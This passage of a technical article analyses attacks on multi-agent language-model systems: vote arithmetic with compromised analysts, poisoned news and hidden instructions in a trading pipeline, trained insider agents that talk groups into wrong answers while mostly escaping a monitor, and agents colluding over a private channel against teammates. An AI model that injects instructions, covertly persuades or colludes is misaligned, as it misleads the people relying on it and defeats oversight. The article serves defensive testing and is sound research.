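1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ = 26.2%

| Voters | Target wins, all sound | Target wins, one compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 26.2% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 16.9% |

Three voters satisfy the 2f + 1 rule for one faulty member, yet the target wins almost three times as often as before. Some of those wins would have happened without the attack, so the attack success rate counts only the days when the clean vote would have gone against the target. That rate is 33.3 per cent with three voters and 17.6 per cent with five.

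The operator can also raise the number of votes needed for a trade. If all three analysts must agree, a compromised one gets its trade only when both others vote for it, 6.3 per cent of the time. But any single analyst can block every trade. Requiring four votes out of five gives a similar 5.1 per cent and still lets a trade through when one analyst votes against it. A blocked BUY means a missed opportunity, while a blocked SELL can leave the firm holding a falling asset, so the operator may want to set different thresholds for the two.

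### When sound analysts make the same mistakes

Agents that are built on the same model or get their information from the same source tend to make errors at the same time. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as a shared failure, a state in which every agent's chance of error changes at once. Within each state, the agents err independently.

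The same idea applies to the example above. Suppose that on one day in five, something such as a misreported earnings figure misleads all the analysts, and each sound analyst votes for the target with probability 0.85. On the other days the probability is 0.10. The average is still 0.25 (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10), but the results change.

| Voters | Independent votes | Votes with shared bad days |
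|---|---|---|
| 3, all sound | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| 3, one compromised | 43.8% | 34.8% |
| 5, all sound | 10.4% | 20.2% |
| 5, one compromised | 26.2% | 23.9% |

When all the voters are sound, going from three to five now barely helps. Adding more would leave the error rate at about 20 per cent, because on a bad day most of them are wrong together.

The compromised analyst, however, does less damage than before. The sound analysts' votes for the target fall mostly on the bad days, when the target would have won anyway, so one extra vote changes the result on fewer days. With three voters, the attack success rate drops from 33.3 to 17.4 per cent. An operator who looked only at that rate could conclude that three near-identical analysts are safer than three independent ones, even though the near-identical analysts choose the target more often when nobody attacks them. Any comparison of voting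 teams should therefore report the clean error rate alongside the attack success rate.

An attacker can also target the shared source. An attacker who causes a bad day by placing a false story that all three analysts read wins 94 per cent of the votes in this example, without tampering with any agent. With five voters, the figure would be 97 per cent.

Grouping the votes can also let fewer compromised agents control the outcome. In one arrangement in *Selective Verification*, nine workers report to three leads, and each lead passes on only its group's majority. Four compromised workers can then control the outcome if two are in each of two groups, whereas a direct vote of all nine would require five. If honest leads pass on their groups' vote counts instead, the final count is the same as in a direct vote.

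### Whether the classical guarantees still apply

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, claims that classical Byzantine guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents. According to Chu, those guarantees assume deterministic, verifiable behavior and a fixed, known number of faulty agents. Chu also credits Jo and Park with proving that language-model agents need new verification methods, which no classical protocol provides.

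The paper that Chu cites, Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), contains no such proof. Its system consists largely of classical parts. Several worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system then combines the scores with a geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. Extreme scores move it much less than they would move an average. The method needs a majority of the evaluators to be honest, the same condition as 2f + 1.

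In one example, nine evaluators scored ten answers, and a dishonest evaluator gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The best answer scored 88.2 points with the geometric median and would have scored 78.9 with a plain average, though it would still have come first.

Jo and Park then kept the eight honest evaluators and added more dishonest ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators and the bad answer with seven. Jo and Park describe seven as beyond the method's limit, but eight honest evaluators out of fifteen are still a majority, and the formula they quote for the geometric median allows seven. The median limits how far dishonest scores can pull the result, but even a limited pull can change which answer comes first. They note that the danger grows when honest evaluators disagree widely, the same weakness as in the vote. This test covered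 a single question, so it illustrates the limit but doesn't establish where it lies for other tasks.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of language-model agents often tolerated more malicious members than the one-third limit in the 1982 theorem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they coped when six of the seven agents (85.7 per cent) were malicious. The theorem still stands, because its limit has to hold for anything a traitor might do. An agent that can solve the problem itself also has a reason to ignore a wrong majority. A trading analyst can't check the majority's answer in this way, because nobody can work out on Monday whether the price will rise by Friday.

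*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts another family of classical algorithms, in which each agent discards extreme values from its neighbours and averages the rest. It also warns against weighting answers by the confidence that agents report, since a faulty agent can claim to be certain. In its method, the agent that receives an answer computes the confidence instead.

Chu's stronger point is that the number of compromised agents can grow during operation, as one agent corrupts the next or a poisoned source reaches several at once. An operator who planned for one faulty voter then has no guarantee. But the agents' randomness does not invalidate the count, because a vote has the same weight however the agent arrived at it. The operator can still use the classical results to work out how many votes or participants the system needs, but has to establish separately how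 often the sound agents agree and how many agents could fail together.

### What happened when the researchers changed the design

Na and colleagues ran the four designs on the same five assets and 61 days as before, with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. They poisoned a tenth of the news, added hidden instructions to a tenth of the social media posts, or tampered with the market analyst's objective. The attack success rates for GPT-4.1 were as follows.

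| Corrupted analyst and target | Majority vote | Peer revision | Chain | Central decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, SELL | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Social media, SELL | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Market, SELL | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| News, BUY | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Social media, BUY | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Market, BUY | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

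When the target was SELL, voting was by far the safest method. Corrupting the market analyst changed one decision out of 304 under voting, compared with more than half under the central decider. Without an attack, the voting system chose HOLD 293 times out of 305 and SELL once, so a false SELL vote almost never had enough support from the sound analysts to form a majority.

BUY votes were much more common. On 44.6 per cent of the days that an attacker could change, at least one sound analyst was already voting BUY, so a single corrupted vote could complete the majority. The poisoned news succeeded against the majority vote at almost the same rate, 44.2 per cent. It succeeded only 23.6 per cent of the time against the central decider, which weighed the news report alongside the other two.

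With both the news and the social media feeds corrupted, the attack's success rate under voting rose to 68.7 per cent. Two analysts that always voted BUY would have won every time, so on nearly a third of the days at least one must have voted differently. Tampering with two analysts' objectives raised the rate only from 9.5 to 12.9 per cent. Controlling a majority of the analysts helps an attacker only if the attack reliably makes them vote as intended.

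An operator can estimate this weakness before running any attack by checking the clean logs for how often at least one of the other analysts votes for the target, BUY or SELL, when the final decision is something else. That share is roughly the most one compromised voter could achieve, as long as the others don't change their votes in response. The operator should calculate it separately for each analyst and each target.

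In Na and colleagues' repeated runs, the success rates for these designs had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The gap between voting and the central decider is much larger than that, but the gap between voting and the chain under poisoned news (44.2 against 41.6 per cent) could be due to chance.

The designs ranked differently with Qwen3. Peer revision was the weakest against poisoned news meant to produce SELL, with an attack success rate of 29.0 per cent, compared with 16.7 for the central decider and 4.1 for voting. Na and colleagues think the false report spread into the other analysts' revisions. When the target was BUY, success rates ran from 40.4 to 93.9 per cent, but Qwen3 chose BUY so often without an attack that each design had only 45 to 106 decisions left to change. Tampering with the market analyst to produce BUY lowered the total number of BUY decisions under peer revision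 and the chain. An operator who switches models therefore has to repeat the test, even if the design stays the same.

### A score for designs, and its limits

Na and colleagues summarise the four designs with an Adversarial Signal Preservation Score (APS), intended as a rough measure of how much of a false report reaches the decision:

APS = (1 − p) / (1 + k)

Here k is the number of stages that combine or revise the reports before the final decision, and p is 1 if the system votes and 0 otherwise. The central decider has k = 0 and scores 1. The chain has k = 1 and scores 0.5, and peer revision has k = 2 and scores 0.33. Voting scores 0 whatever k is. A lower score is supposed to mean a safer design.

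The formula assumes that each extra stage weakens a false report and that a vote eliminates it. The experiment contradicts both assumptions. Peer revision seems to have strengthened the poisoned news under Qwen3, and the poisoned news got through the vote 44.2 per cent of the time under GPT-4.1. The formula also does not include how many voters there are or how many are corrupted, so a vote with two corrupted analysts out of three still scores 0.

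Na and colleagues present the score as a heuristic introduced after they saw the results. It has no numbers to fit to the data, but they chose which features to count when they already knew the order they wanted to explain, so its agreement with the same four designs is not an independent test.

When the success rates were averaged for each design, they correlated strongly with the score, at 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3. But each correlation has only four points, and four designs can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a strong correlation could arise by chance. Across all 240 combinations of model, design, attack, target and asset, the rank correlation was only 0.18. For Qwen3 with SELL as the target, it was practically zero. The formula can remind an operator to ask how many agents handle a report and whether they vote, but this evidence is too weak to justify choosing a design by its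 score.

### The design that earned most also lost most

Na and colleagues also ran two of the attacks for the whole quarter, with GPT-4.1 as the model and BUY as the target. They compared each portfolio with one that bought the same asset at the start and held it. The figures are percentage points above or below that benchmark, averaged over the five assets.

| Design | No attack | Poisoned news | Hidden instructions in posts |
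|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Peer revision | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
| Central decider | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Chain | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

Voting scored highest without an attack but lost about 12 points under either attack. The central decider's score started lower and fell by only 1.45 points under the hidden instructions.

The voting system's caution probably explains why it led the benchmark in the clean run and lost that lead under attack. It issued only 11 BUY decisions in the clean run, so much of its money may have stayed in cash while prices fell. A forced BUY moved that money into the asset, where it would have stayed because the analysts almost never agreed to sell. The portfolio then behaved like the benchmark, which would explain the near-zero advantage in the table. In a rising quarter, the same attack might have increased the voting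 system's profit, so these returns are weak evidence that voting is financially fragile in general.

### Whether several agents are safer than one

Na and colleagues gave a single agent the same inputs and attacked it in the same ways, with BUY as the target. With GPT-4.1, the attacks succeeded against the single agent 70.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 29.1 per cent for peer revision, 35.0 for voting, 39.5 for the central decider and 48.1 for the chain. With Qwen3, they succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time against the single agent and between 60.1 and 82.2 per cent against the four designs. Dividing the work lowered the success rate in every case, though only slightly for the central decider with Qwen3.

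Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, reached the opposite conclusion for a different threat. In their tests, the agents are sound, but a malicious user asks for a harmful task that the system should refuse. They compared 13 configurations on browser, coding and desktop tasks. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed in four of those configurations.

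| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Central coordinator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists in direct contact | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Most of the multi-agent designs completed more harmful tasks than the single agent did. The design with a central coordinator was the riskiest design for browser tasks and the safest multi-agent design for the other two kinds of task. The desktop figures come from only 44 tasks, so the difference between 4.5 and 15.9 per cent is five tasks.

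Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to what each agent can see. A specialist that receives only "click this button" cannot recognise the harmful plan behind it. In the browser tests, the specialists in direct contact could see the whole goal and refused more often. In the coding chain, a harmful request reached the later agents looking like an ordinary specification. Specialists working under a central coordinator or in a chain also did slightly better than the single agent on harmless browser tasks, so testing ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem.

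The model mattered as much as the design. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. On the desktop, however, it completed 11.4 per cent alone and 15.9 per cent when a planner simply handed the work to a second agent. Letting agents see each other's full history consistently reduced harmful completions in only one of six comparisons. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, likewise concludes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and what the operator wants to protect.

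The two experiments are compatible. Having several analysts can limit the effect of one false report because the others have different evidence. But splitting a task into fragments can keep each agent from seeing the information it would need to object. Hagag and colleagues did not test agents that an attacker had compromised, so we can't use their percentages to predict how a trading pipeline would respond to a compromised agent.

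### Separating the safety check from the final decision

No way of combining reports helps if an attacker reaches the agent that acts on the result. In Na and colleagues' full pipeline, for example, a false order to the risk manager almost always succeeded. The central decider is exposed in the same way. A vote avoids this problem at its last step because the program that counts the votes doesn't read text that could mislead it.

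In a safer arrangement, one agent or a vote proposes the trade, and a separate check can only approve or block it. An attack then has to get past both. Suppose it fools the proposer 90 per cent of the time and the check 20 per cent of the time. If those failures are independent, the bad trade goes through 18 per cent of the time. If they tend to coincide, the rate can rise to at most 20 per cent, because the check still blocks the trade the other 80 per cent of the time. The operator has to measure the check's failure rate under the same attack, since a check that reads the same poisoned text may fail much more often than usual.

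Part of the check can be an ordinary program that enforces a maximum order size, a maximum holding in one stock and a ban on transfers to unknown accounts. It should take the portfolio's holdings from the broker's records, not from the agents' messages. False news cannot change these limits, but the program will approve any bad trade within them.

An agent must see the whole case to judge whether a permitted trade makes sense. Hagag and colleagues' results suggest that a checker that receives only the last instruction will miss what is wrong with it. But the more of the analysts' material the checker reads, the more likely it is to be misled by the same false report. Giving it a different model and an independent news source would reduce this risk but cost more.

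The check can also fail by blocking too much. If an attacker controls it, the firm may be unable to sell a falling asset, so the operator needs to decide in advance who can overrule a refusal and how quickly.

Na and colleagues recommend an additional check but did not rerun the attack with one in place, and Hagag and colleagues left out dedicated monitors and other safeguards. The case for a separate check therefore rests on the structure of the system and on one very damaging failure. An operator can test the check directly by sending the same false order to the risk manager with and without it, and counting the bad trades that get through and the good ones that it blocks.

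## Testing whether one member can talk a group into a bad plan

Voting limits a corrupted agent's influence to its own vote only if the other agents have already decided. In a discussion, agents read each other's arguments and revise their answers before voting, so a corrupted agent can also change how the others vote.

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether an insider, a compromised agent taking part as an ordinary member, could talk a group into wrong answers. The insider discussed multiple-choice questions with three sound agents, but only the sound agents' final answers counted. Their majority was right 69.1 per cent of the time without an attack and 25.6 per cent with the insider. The 2f + 1 rule for voting offered no protection because every vote came from a sound agent.

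### Recording every agent's position

To test a group for this weakness, the tester replaces one member with an insider and keeps the task, the other agents and their instructions fixed. The comparison group needs a sound agent in the same seat, because an empty seat would also change the discussion. The tester records every agent's answer before the discussion and after each round. In this invented example, the insider wants a BUY and only the three sound agents vote.

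| Stage | Sound agents' positions, clean run | Sound agents' positions, with insider |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | HOLD, HOLD, SELL | HOLD, HOLD, SELL |
| After round 1 | HOLD, HOLD, SELL | BUY, HOLD, SELL |
| After round 2 | HOLD, HOLD, HOLD | BUY, BUY, SELL |
| Decision | HOLD | BUY |

The tester could see from the final decision alone that the attack worked. The full record also shows which agent gave way first and that a vote on the agents' first answers would have produced a HOLD.

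Uncompromised agents also change their answers by chance. Ju and colleagues gave the same agent the same material twice. The agent repeated its answer 58 per cent of the time in the first round of a debate, 79 per cent in the second, 86 per cent in the third and 90 per cent in the final submission. As with the trading pipeline, the tester should repeat the clean run as well as the attacked one. Starting both discussions from the same stored first answers also helps.

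The tester should store the messages as well as the positions, because a record of votes alone would leave most changes of answer unexplained. When agents in these debates changed their answers, they moved to the clear favourite of the previous round only 27 per cent of the time. A model given the arguments as well as the votes predicted 66 per cent of the changes correctly.

### Blocking an agreement

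An insider can cause a wrong decision or prevent the group from reaching one. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the second outcome with a game. Three sound agents and a fourth member each start with a random whole number from 0 to 20, and the sound agents have ten rounds to settle on the same number. They can settle on any number, so the game measures agreement but doesn't measure judgement.

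Ju and colleagues later used the same game with a different model. The two papers have three authors in common, so neither independently confirms the other. Both teams built a simulation of the sound agents from records of earlier games, then trained an insider against it by trial and error. The table gives the share of games in which the sound agents agreed.

| Insider | GPT-4o groups (Sun and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B groups (Ju and colleagues) |
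|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 45.8% |
| Picks numbers at random | Not tested | 30.4% |
| Picks the end of the line farthest from the others | Not tested | 24.4% |
| Has instructions to block agreement, but no training | 86% | 32.4% |
| Trained to choose a number | 83% | 23.2% |
| Trained to choose a number and write the message | Not tested | 14.0% |

Each kind of insider clearly reduced agreement in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence that training made the insider more effective is weaker. Each figure comes from 500 games, so the gap of three percentage points between the two insiders could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary.

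They also report that games took longer with an insider. The average was 4.32 rounds without one, 4.56 with the untrained insider and 4.91 with the trained one. However, a game without agreement runs for all ten rounds. If the averages count those games as ten rounds, the groups that did agree took about four rounds in every condition, so the insider seems to have caused more groups to fail without slowing down the rest.

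The effect depended on the group's members. Sun and colleagues instructed each sound agent to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral. The trained insider cut agreement from 96 to 70 per cent in groups with two stubborn agents and one suggestible agent, but agreement rose from 82 to 96 per cent in groups with two stubborn agents and one neutral agent. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the increase may be due to chance. Still, a tester who tried only the groups with a neutral agent would have concluded that the insider was harmless.

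Keeping the agents' instructions secret would have given little protection. Another version of the insider did not know at first which agents were stubborn or suggestible, but it worked this out from their behaviour in one game and then held agreement to 84 per cent.

Ju and colleagues' results show why a test needs crude baselines. An insider told to block agreement did no better than one that picked numbers at random, so its arguments may have contributed nothing. A trained insider did much better when it also wrote its own messages, which is stronger evidence of persuasion.

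A group's level of agreement without an insider is a poor predictor of how well it resists one. Ju and colleagues tried the same insider, without retraining it, on groups built from six other models. With the insider present, agreement fell from 95.5 to 20.7 per cent among Qwen2.5-32B agents, but only from 94.1 to 75.3 per cent among Gemma-3-12B agents.

### Turning right answers into wrong ones

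For an operator, a confident wrong decision may be worse than no decision. Ju and colleagues tested whether an insider could talk a group into a wrong answer, using 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. In the first of three rounds, each agent answered independently. In the other two, the agents exchanged arguments before submitting final answers. The insider argued for a randomly chosen wrong option. Each condition had 1,200 debates, three for each question.

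| Insider | Share of sound agents' final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained, with instructions to argue for the wrong option | 61.0% |
| Strongest trained persuader from earlier research | 42.8% |
| Ju and colleagues' trained insider | 25.4% |

The trained insider caused a drop of more than 43 points, compared with eight for the untrained one. An operator who tested only with an untrained insider might have accepted the risk.

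The insider could even win arguments about simple arithmetic. Asked for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a sound agent answered 10, read the insider's claim that the sum was 12, and changed its answer to 12.

The group was easier to persuade than a typical one, because one of the three sound agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible. But that can't explain the whole result. The three agents were right 25.4 per cent of the time on average, so even if the suggestible agent was always wrong, the two neutral agents averaged at most 38 per cent.

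The comparison with the earlier persuader also favours the new insider, which had trained on MMLU-Pro questions, while the earlier persuader had trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The two did about equally well on 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen. The new insider was still stronger on medical licensing questions, which neither had trained on. It reduced accuracy from 84.0 to 33.7 per cent, while the earlier persuader reduced it to about 45 per cent.

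Reading the transcripts afterwards did little to identify the insider. A monitoring model found the insider in 13.0 per cent of the attacked debates, and it wrongly accused an agent in 20.5 per cent of the debates that had no insider.

### What sways a single deciding agent

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a central decider one message from each of five peers, with no further discussion, and changed one feature of the messages at a time. Corrupted peers all argued for the same wrong answer.

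They first tested for conformity by varying the number of corrupted peers. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, with the same model used in every role.

| Corrupted peers out of five | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No peers consulted | 46.8% | 42.2% |
| 0 | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 40.8% |
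| 3 | 41.2% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 8.3% |

Sound peers improved GPT-4o's accuracy by seven points. With two corrupted peers, it did about as well as it would have done alone, and with three it did worse. Qwen2.5-14B gained almost nothing from sound peers, and its accuracy fell sharply once the corrupted ones formed a majority. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model designed to reason before answering, was also vulnerable. On one set of questions about social bias, its accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent with two corrupted peers to 66.8 per cent with three.

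Ko and colleagues then tested what they call perceived expertise by making the corrupted peers more capable. On MMLU-Pro, a deciding agent running Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9 per cent when its three corrupted peers used the same model and 22.6 per cent when they used the 14-billion-parameter version. Nobody told the deciding agent which model its peers were using. The experiment does not show whether the agent treated better writing as a sign of expertise or the larger model made better arguments.

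The third feature was the length of the argument, which tested the effect of a dominant speaker. One corrupted peer argued its case in three paragraphs instead of one sentence. On the social bias questions, this lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 3 to 4 points. The larger model lost about 10 points when the text contained the answer, but almost nothing when the correct response was that the text did not contain it.

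Rhetorical style had the least consistent effect. Three corrupted peers stressed their credibility, presented a logical case or appealed to emotion, but none of these styles hurt the smaller model more than plain arguments did. The larger model lost up to 7 points on social bias questions when the text left the answer open, and no points when the text stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, credibility and logic were the most effective. A tester can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to persuade.

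One corrupted peer in five did little harm here, whereas a single insider in Ju and colleagues' study overturned most of the right answers in a group of four. Training probably explains part of the difference. Repeated discussion could explain more, because an agent that changes its mind in one round argues for the wrong answer in the next, and the agents that still hold the right answer then face two opponents. The round-by-round record would show whether this happened. Several rounds aren't always necessary, since a persuasive researcher in the trading pipeline changed about half of the attackable decisions after one round of debate.

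### Persuasion compared with nonsense

Many robustness tests use a corrupted agent that sends nonsense, which is easier to build than a persuasive one. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes one in a benchmark of teams that work in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each team has four agents with different jobs, such as legal research and document drafting. The corrupted member, called a Byzantine agent, gives inconsistent or nonsensical answers, sabotages its tools or adds irrelevant material. This is a narrower range of behaviour than the term "Byzantine fault" covers.

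Across ten models and three ways of organising the team, this agent succeeded in 20 to 70 per cent of cases. With GPT-4o, the rate was 38 per cent under a central coordinator, 48 per cent when agents took fixed turns and 28 per cent when they chose who went next. In a separate test, two agents with similar jobs deliberately contradicted each other, which succeeded in 4 to 32 per cent of cases. Each rate comes from 50 cases, and the ten cases in each field are too few to rank the fields.

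These rates show that nonsense can do serious damage outside finance, but they don't measure persuasion. When each agent has its own job, a corrupted one can ruin the result without convincing anyone, just by doing its part badly. Some of the teams were also unreliable without an attack. GPT-4o completed 79 per cent of a separate set of harmless tasks under the central coordinator and 49 per cent with fixed turns. To find out how much of the damage the nonsense caused, a tester would have to rerun the attacked tasks with an uncorrupted agent in the same role.

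Kavathekar and colleagues remark that nonsense is easier to detect than persuasion, but they did not test a persuasive insider. In the numbers game, Ju and colleagues tested a filter against both a random insider and a trained one. The filter hid the highest and lowest numbers each agent received, along with the messages that came with them. It raised agreement from 30.4 to 66.1 per cent with the random insider, but only from 14.0 to 23.3 per cent with the trained one. Testing the filter only against the random insider would have made it look much more effective than it was against the trained one.

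### Remedies and what they cost

Ju and colleagues tested four remedies in their debates. The first three hide some messages from the sound agents, and the fourth retrains the agents. The table gives the share of the sound agents' final answers that were right.

| Remedy | All members sound | With the trained insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Hide the dissenting answer with the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
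| Hide answers held with less confidence than the reader's own | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Hide the answer that a checking model rates lowest, if it rates below the reader's own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Train the sound agents to resist | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The filters lowered accuracy by at most one point when every member was sound, but none of them restored even half of the lost accuracy. Their effect on sound groups also depends on the task. In the numbers game, the checking model cut agreement in sound groups from 45.8 to 25.1 per cent, while the confidence filter raised it to 71.5 per cent. With the trained insider present, both left agreement at about 14 per cent, the same as with no remedy.

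Like voting, hiding the least popular answer can silence a lone dissenter who is right, and a quiz may not reveal this drawback.

Retraining worked far better. Ju and colleagues collected the sound agents' replies from attacked debates and trained the agents to prefer those that matched their answers in the clean debate on the same question. The training did not require the correct answers. The retrained agents also resisted the earlier persuader, scoring 68.1 per cent against it. But nobody retrained the insider against the new agents, as a determined attacker would. The agents' score in clean debates suggests that they had not just started refusing to change their answers, but it does not show how often one agent with the right answer could still convince the others.

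Asking for independent answers before the discussion protects the decision only if the system uses those answers, for example by voting on them directly or by pausing any trade where the first and final votes differ. Ju and colleagues' debates began with independent answers, but the sound agents then abandoned theirs. Voting directly on the first answers gives up whatever the discussion would have added. Ko and colleagues' results give a rough idea of that loss: consulting sound peers raised GPT-4o's score on the science questions by seven points and Qwen2.5-14B's by almost nothing.

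Limiting the number of rounds gives an insider less time to persuade, but it also gives sound agents less time to agree. Ju and colleagues measured this in the numbers game, with four sound agents and a fifth member that was either neutral or the insider.

| Round limit | Agreement, all sound | Agreement, with insider |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 23.0% |
| 50 | 64.4% | 35.0% |

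Stopping at 10 rounds instead of 50 lowered agreement by 25 points when no member was compromised. It also helped the insider, who wanted the group to fail to agree. An insider that wants a wrong answer might do worse with fewer rounds, but the debates always had three rounds, so these results can't show whether that is true. The operator also has to decide what happens when time runs out. If the default is HOLD, an attacker who wants to prevent a sale only needs to keep the group arguing until then.

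Restricting who hears whom is another option. Ju and colleagues connected six agents in different patterns in the numbers game. When everyone communicated through the insider, the attack cut agreement from 24.1 to 1.8 per cent. When a stubborn, uncompromised agent was at the centre and the insider at the edge, agreement was 80.4 per cent without the attack and 88.1 with it. That arrangement looks safe partly because any shared number counts as success. In a real decision, a stubborn central agent would also impose its own mistakes on the group.

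None of these four studies tested whether checking claims against shared records would stop an insider. The method suits claims that have a definite answer, such as a sum, a company's reported revenue or the number of shares the firm holds. It cannot settle a forecast, and if the record is false, every agent will receive the same false confirmation. It could also delay a true report that is not yet in the records. A tester can run the same discussions with and without the check, count the false claims it stops and the true ones it rejects, and see whether the sound agents keep their original answers more often with it.

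## Testing a cooperating team for collusion

The insider in those debates worked alone. When several team members collude, each member's choice can look sensible, and the harm may appear only when a tester examines the choices together. Teams with a common goal suit this kind of test because the tester can calculate how far the team fell short of that goal and which members bore the loss. Nakamura and colleagues designed Colosseum to test teams in this way.

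### Writing the team's goal as a sum

The tester first turns the goal into a score. In the software-ticket environment, each agent represents one engineer, who ends up claiming one ticket or none. The team's score is

(bonus × tickets claimed) + (bonus × their total priority) − total cost − (penalty × duplicate claims)

The two bonuses can differ in size. A ticket costs an agent more if the agent lacks the right skills or enough free hours. Each agent knows only its own costs, so the team has to talk to find a good plan.

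Computer scientists call this a distributed constraint optimization problem. It is distributed because each decision belongs to one agent, and nobody decides everything. The constraints are the ways in which one choice affects the value of another, as when two engineers claim the same ticket. Optimization means finding the set of choices with the highest total score:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

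Here x is the full list of choices, and each f is a smaller score that depends on only some of them.

Because the score is a sum, the tester can change one agent's choice and recompute the total without rerunning the conversation. If the problem is small enough, a program can also find the best joint plan by trying every combination of choices. The agents then talk in rounds and commit to their choices, and the tester compares the result with that plan.

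### Measuring who lost

Regret is the gap between the best reward available and the reward obtained. Overall regret measures this gap for the whole team, on a scale from 0 for the best joint plan to 1 for the worst. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition collusive if its choices reduce the team's reward by at least a set amount. Ordinary agents rarely find the best joint plan, so in practice the researchers compare the team's performance with its performance in normal operation.

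An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition regret is the average regret of the agents in the coalition. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus coalition regret.

In this invented example, agents A and B form the coalition.

| Agent | Reward obtained | Best reward from changing its own choice | Regret |
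|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| B | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The average regret is 0.5 inside the coalition and 2.5 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 2. The team earned 21 in total. If the best joint plan would have earned 26 and the worst 6, overall regret is (26 − 21) / (26 − 6), or 0.25.

An advantage of 2 doesn't prove collusion, because A and B may have had easier choices or C and D may have made mistakes on their own. So the tester has to run the same problem without the coalition and measure how much the advantage changes.

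The measure can also miss a coalition that claims the best tickets first. If C and D then choose as well as they can from the remaining tickets, neither could do better by switching alone, so both have a regret of zero. Comparing each agent's reward with its reward in the normal run would reveal C and D's loss.

The calculation also requires the tester to know who is in the coalition. A team of six has 15 possible pairs, so a tester who checks them all should expect a few to look suspicious by chance.

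Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. Three people rated 36 of the same conversations to check its scores. The model's scores agreed with the people's ratings about as well as one person's ratings agreed with the others'. The people disagreed with each other more about manipulation than about whether collusion had occurred.

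### A private channel between two ordinary agents

Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment tested whether agents collude without instructions to do so. They ran 19 models on ten versions of the problem, first with one public channel and then with an extra private channel between two agents chosen at random. The agents' instructions stayed the same, and nothing hinted that the pair should use the channel against the other agents. In a further condition, the pair had the private channel and was told to maximise its combined reward.

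| Condition | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose judge score rose by at least one point |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, ordinary instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel, instruction to favour the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel, but a rise in the advantage in 11 of 19 models is weak support for this. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in about half the models by chance, and in 11 or more of them about 32 per cent of the time. A rise in 15 or more would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

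The paper's own significance tests, which use the size of each change as well as its direction, support the same conclusion. Across the 19 models, with ordinary instructions, the private channel raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to +1.19), which is compatible with no effect. The judge's score rose by 0.51 points (interval 0.35 to 0.71), a small but real increase in how collusive the pair's messages looked.

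Some individual models may still behave differently. Nakamura and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini for a larger test, with 50 versions of the problem instead of 10, because its advantage had risen a lot. In the larger test, the advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because picking a model with a large effect favours one whose first result was inflated by chance. If the 50 versions include the original 10, the average still contains some of that inflation, and the 40 new versions alone would be a fairer test.

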